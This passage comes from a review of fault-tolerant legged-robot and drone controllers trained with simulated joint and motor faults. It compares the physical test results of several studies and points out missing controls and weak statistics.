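The MAVEN drone study is consistent with this, since its adaptive policy matched a specialist's time at the drone's normal weight. Zhou and colleagues trained that policy for about 4.9 billion steps, 49 times as many as the Delft policies, and used a larger network. The two studies also differ in their simulators and in what they varied, so longer training is only one possible reason for the different results.

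### Locked joints on a four-legged robot

Most early studies of fault training, including the one of the simulated Ant, did not use physical robots. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested locked joints on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They compared their fault-trained policy with the robot's built-in controller and with a policy trained in the same way but without faults, a control that many later trials lack.

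Both learned policies used the last second of sensor readings and commands, and neither received a signal identifying the locked joint. The table shows how long the robot kept going, up to 20 seconds. "Software" means a program restricted the commands to the joint, and "brace" means a 3D-printed part held the joint.

| Controller | Hip, software | Thigh, software | Lower leg, software | Lower leg, brace |
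|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-trained | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Nominal-trained | 20 s | 4 s | 1 s | 7 s |
| Built-in | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 s |

On the real robot, the fault-trained policy lasted 16 seconds longer than the nominal-trained policy with a locked thigh joint, and 19 seconds longer with a software lock on the lower leg. With a locked hip, both policies lasted the full time. Liu and colleagues don't report how many runs these figures represent. When they locked several joints at once, which had never happened in training, the fault-trained policy still moved the robot forward.

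The hardware results include no score for a healthy robot, but Liu and colleagues measured the robot's speed in simulation before each joint locked. The target was 0.5 metres per second. The nominal-trained policy averaged 0.55 and the fault-trained policy 0.57, so fault training did not slow the healthy robot, but it did move its speed slightly further from the target. After the lock, the speeds fell to 0.42 and 0.47 respectively. No figures compare how often the two policies fell while the robot was healthy.

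The fault-trained policy looks better on hardware than in simulation, where half of its robots fell within about 12 seconds of the lock. The simulated ground had slopes and obstacles, some too high for even a healthy A1 to climb easily. If the physical robot walked on easier ground, that would explain why it survived every trial. Half of the nominal-trained policy's simulated robots fell within about 4 seconds.

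Two years later, Hou and colleagues moved their fault-tolerant controller to a physical four-legged robot, the SOLO8. The controller has separate policies for healthy, unpowered and locked joints, and it coped with both electrical and mechanical failures.

### Software faults and mechanical faults

Faults imposed by software are convenient because a researcher can start one at any moment, on any joint, and undo it afterwards. But they can put quite different forces on the robot than physical faults do. Suppose a joint is jammed, its controller has a stiffness of 30 newton-metres per radian, and the policy commands an angle 0.5 radians from the jammed position. If a brace holds the joint, the motor pushes against it with 15 newton-metres. If software instead limits the command to within 0.05 radians of the jammed position, the motor pushes with only 1.5 newton-metres.

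Liu and colleagues measured this difference on the A1. The braced joint moved within a range of about 0.15 radians, and its motor produced large torques, as in their simulations. Under a software lock, the torque was much lower, and the joint sometimes moved past its intended limit because only the motor was holding it. They consider large torques in a locked joint a major factor in the simulated robots' failures, so a software lock may fail to reproduce part of the danger of a jam.

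The policy trained without faults lasted 7 seconds with the brace but only 1 second with a software lock on the same type of joint. The brace can carry some of the body's weight without help from the motor, which might make the leg a better support. The brace was also in place from the start of the run, while the software lock began when the robot was already walking. A software fault can therefore be easier or harder to handle than the mechanical fault it simulates.

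Power loss is simpler to imitate, since a program can set a motor's torque to zero. But the joint's angle sensor keeps working in these tests, whereas a real electrical fault might disable it too. Most of these policies use every joint's angle as input, so a failed sensor could cause as much trouble as a failed motor.

A robot's own safety system may also respond to a fault by cutting power to every motor, and then a fault-tolerant policy can't help. Liu and colleagues note that commercial four-legged robots can shut down the whole system when a motor overheats or a sensor signal is lost. The Go2, for example, shuts down when a motor gets too hot.

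Zhou and colleagues created a physical fault by replacing one of their drone's propellers with a smaller one. They used three sizes, which reduced the rotor's thrust by about 30%, 45% and 70% at a typical hover. A smaller propeller produces less thrust at every motor speed, and the imbalance makes the drone tend to roll or yaw. They mounted each size on a different rotor, so that a policy that compensated for only one rotor would fail.

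Their adaptive policy completed two courses with each propeller, one with 5 waypoints and one with 13. It had trained with losses of up to 50%, so the smallest propeller was outside its training range. All six flights used this policy. The researchers compared the nominal-trained and randomized policies only in simulation, where, at a 60% loss, the randomized policy completed 31% of courses and the adaptive policy completed more than 70%.

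Lee and colleagues report on the DreamFLEX project page that their fault-estimating controller worked during an actual failure of the robot as well as during failures they triggered. The robot also crossed steps, bumps and soft ground indoors with faults in its rear leg joints, although its training in simulation did not include soft ground. These results are encouraging evidence that training with simulated faults can prepare a controller for real ones, but one actual failure is not enough to estimate a success rate.

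### Motor power loss on a 68 kg robot

Most legged robots in these trials are small. A heavy robot has less spare motor strength for its weight, so it can't avoid a fall as easily by taking quick extra steps. Gravina and colleagues trained their policy for the Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, and let the policy adjust the robot's stepping rate.

In addition to 12 joint targets, the policy outputs a number a that sets how many strides the robot should take per second:

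stride frequency = 1.25 + 1.25 × a

With a = 0, a stride takes 0.8 seconds, or 40 control steps. With a = 0.2, it takes about 0.67 seconds. The stride frequency sets when each foot should be on the ground, and the policy earns a reward for keeping to this schedule. A leg with a fault is exempt, so the policy can drag it, hold it up or keep using it, whichever works best.

In training, faults begin at random moments and grow more severe as the robot improves. Each joint's first fault is at k = 0.25, and the joint needs at least 20 successful episodes to go from there to complete power loss. The policy therefore trains with healthy motors and very weak ones but almost nothing in between, since ordinary randomization changes the controller's stiffness by only about 20% either way. A motor at half strength would be a fault this policy hasn't trained on, although a milder one than those it has.

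Gravina and colleagues simulated 1,024 robots on stepped terrain and cut the power to a random motor in each. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded to them by walking on its other three legs. A leg with a failed hip motor could still help with balance. The final policy used its three most recent observations, because longer histories added little.

The researchers also compared the policy with adjustable timing to one that had no timetable. Both switched to three legs when a front knee failed at 0.7 metres per second. With adjustable timing, the steps were more regular and the healthy joints accelerated less. The stride frequency rose whenever the robot stood on one leg and fell when it stood on two.

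Before the hardware test, the researchers ran the policy in a different simulator, using the software that controls the real robot. This added communication delays that training had not included. The simulated robot still climbed stairs of a new size after losing a hip motor and crossed 13-degree ramps after losing a knee motor.

The physical test was much narrower. The Kyon walked on flat ground and kept walking after software cut the torque to its rear left knee. The trained policy normally receives a map of the ground's height, but the robot had no system for producing one, so the researchers set those inputs to zero. They show the run in a series of photographs and give no measurements of speed, error or survival. The work shows that fault training can transfer to a heavy robot. However, the simulated scores cover only the period after the fault, and no policy in the study trained without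 faults, so the results don't show how much fault training reduces normal performance or improves faulted performance.

### Repeated trials and demonstrations

Zhong and colleagues ran 180 physical trials with a Go2 fitted with an arm, far more than most researchers do. The robot had to pick an object up off the ground and put it on a table. They ran 20 trials for each combination of three table heights and three kinds of fault. They had trained the policy on weak and dead motors but not on locked joints. Each cell shows the number of trials in which the robot stayed up, then the number in which it completed the task.

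| Table height | Weak motor | Dead motor | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20, 19 | 20, 18 | 19, 16 |
| 75 cm | 20, 18 | 19, 16 | 17, 14 |
| 90 cm | 19, 16 | 16, 13 | 14, 9 |

The robot stayed upright in 50 of 60 trials with a locked joint. The highest table was the hardest because the robot had to tilt its body steeply upward to reach it. The module that limits risky tilts sometimes kept the robot from falling there, but also stopped it from reaching the table.

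The drop in survival from weak motors to locked joints may partly reflect which joint was faulty. In the examples that Zhong and colleagues describe, the weak motor was in a hip, the dead one in a thigh and the locked joint in a lower leg. In their simulations, lower-leg faults were the hardest and hip faults the easiest. The survival rates are also imprecise, since surviving 14 of 20 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 48% to 85%. The physical trials did not include healthy robots or Robo-Duet, the earlier controller without fault training, which was compared only in simulation.

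*Beyond Topology* reports measurements from a physical Go2 with and without a fault. The researchers trained seven kinds of network, all with a dead motor in 30% of episodes. In one test, the healthy robot followed a figure-eight path for 60 seconds. In another, the robot was told to walk forward at 1 metre per second with its rear right lower-leg motor off. The table shows the average speed error, in metres per second, for an ordinary network and two of the structured ones. A robot that stood still in the test with a fault would have an error of 1.

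| Network | Healthy | Dead motor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| All legs interchangeable, with mirrored training data | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Left-right symmetry built in | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The policies performed similarly on a healthy robot but very differently with a dead motor. Healthy performance therefore gave little indication of how well a policy would handle the fault. All the policies were trained with the same faults, in 30% of episodes, but this did not guarantee a fault-tolerant policy.

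In simulation, the network with interchangeable legs had done worse than the ordinary one, with a speed error of 0.29 against 0.08 on a healthy robot and a lower average return with dead lower-leg motors. In this test on the real robot, it did much better than the ordinary network with the dead motor. The reversal could easily be luck, because the researchers ran each policy only twice with the fault, to avoid damaging the Go2, and reported the run in which the robot stayed up longer. Picking the better of two runs favours policies whose results vary widely.

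Turrisi and colleagues tested their mixture of experts, which has a separate network for each fault condition, on rougher ground. A person steered a healthy Go2 over rocks with a joystick. The researchers then disabled both hind legs, and the robot returned to its starting point across flat ground using only its front legs. Finally, they restored the hind legs, disabled the left one, and sent the robot over the rocks again on three legs. The demonstration shows that the robot could change gait as legs failed and recovered. Because it involved only one controller and no measured comparison, it doesn't show whether the experts were better than a single network outside simulation.

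### The missing control

These trials leave most combinations of training and test conditions unmeasured. The table shows which combinations researchers measured on a physical robot. It omits the demonstrations with the Kyon and the mixture of experts, which produced no scores.

| Study | Trained nominal, tested nominal | Trained nominal, tested with faults | Trained with faults, tested nominal | Trained with faults, tested with faults |
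|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| *Beyond Topology* | no | no | yes | yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, propeller test | no | no | no | yes |

Only the 2022 study provides enough data to calculate how much fault training improves a physical robot's performance under faults, and none shows how much it reduces normal performance. The 2025 and 2026 trials did not test a policy trained without faults on the same robot. The Delft flights come closest to measuring the loss in normal performance, but they tested training with physical variation in general. Their result suggests that fault training might help a healthy robot by making its policy less dependent on an exact model, or slow it down by adding more variation than it needs.

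Risk to the robot is one reason for the gap. A policy with no fault training may fall as soon as a joint fails, and Liu and colleagues used a safety rope to protect the A1. Measuring any loss of normal performance from fault training is much less risky, because both policies run on a healthy robot, and researchers could do it before testing any faults.

Such a test should measure speed and accuracy as well as falls. If a policy falls in 5% of healthy runs, it has about a 36% chance of completing 20 such runs without falling. Continuous measurements like speed and accuracy can show a difference in fewer runs. The Delft drones' rewards varied so little between flights that three flights were enough to distinguish the 10% specialist from the 30% one. As in simulation, the test needs several separately trained policies of each kind.
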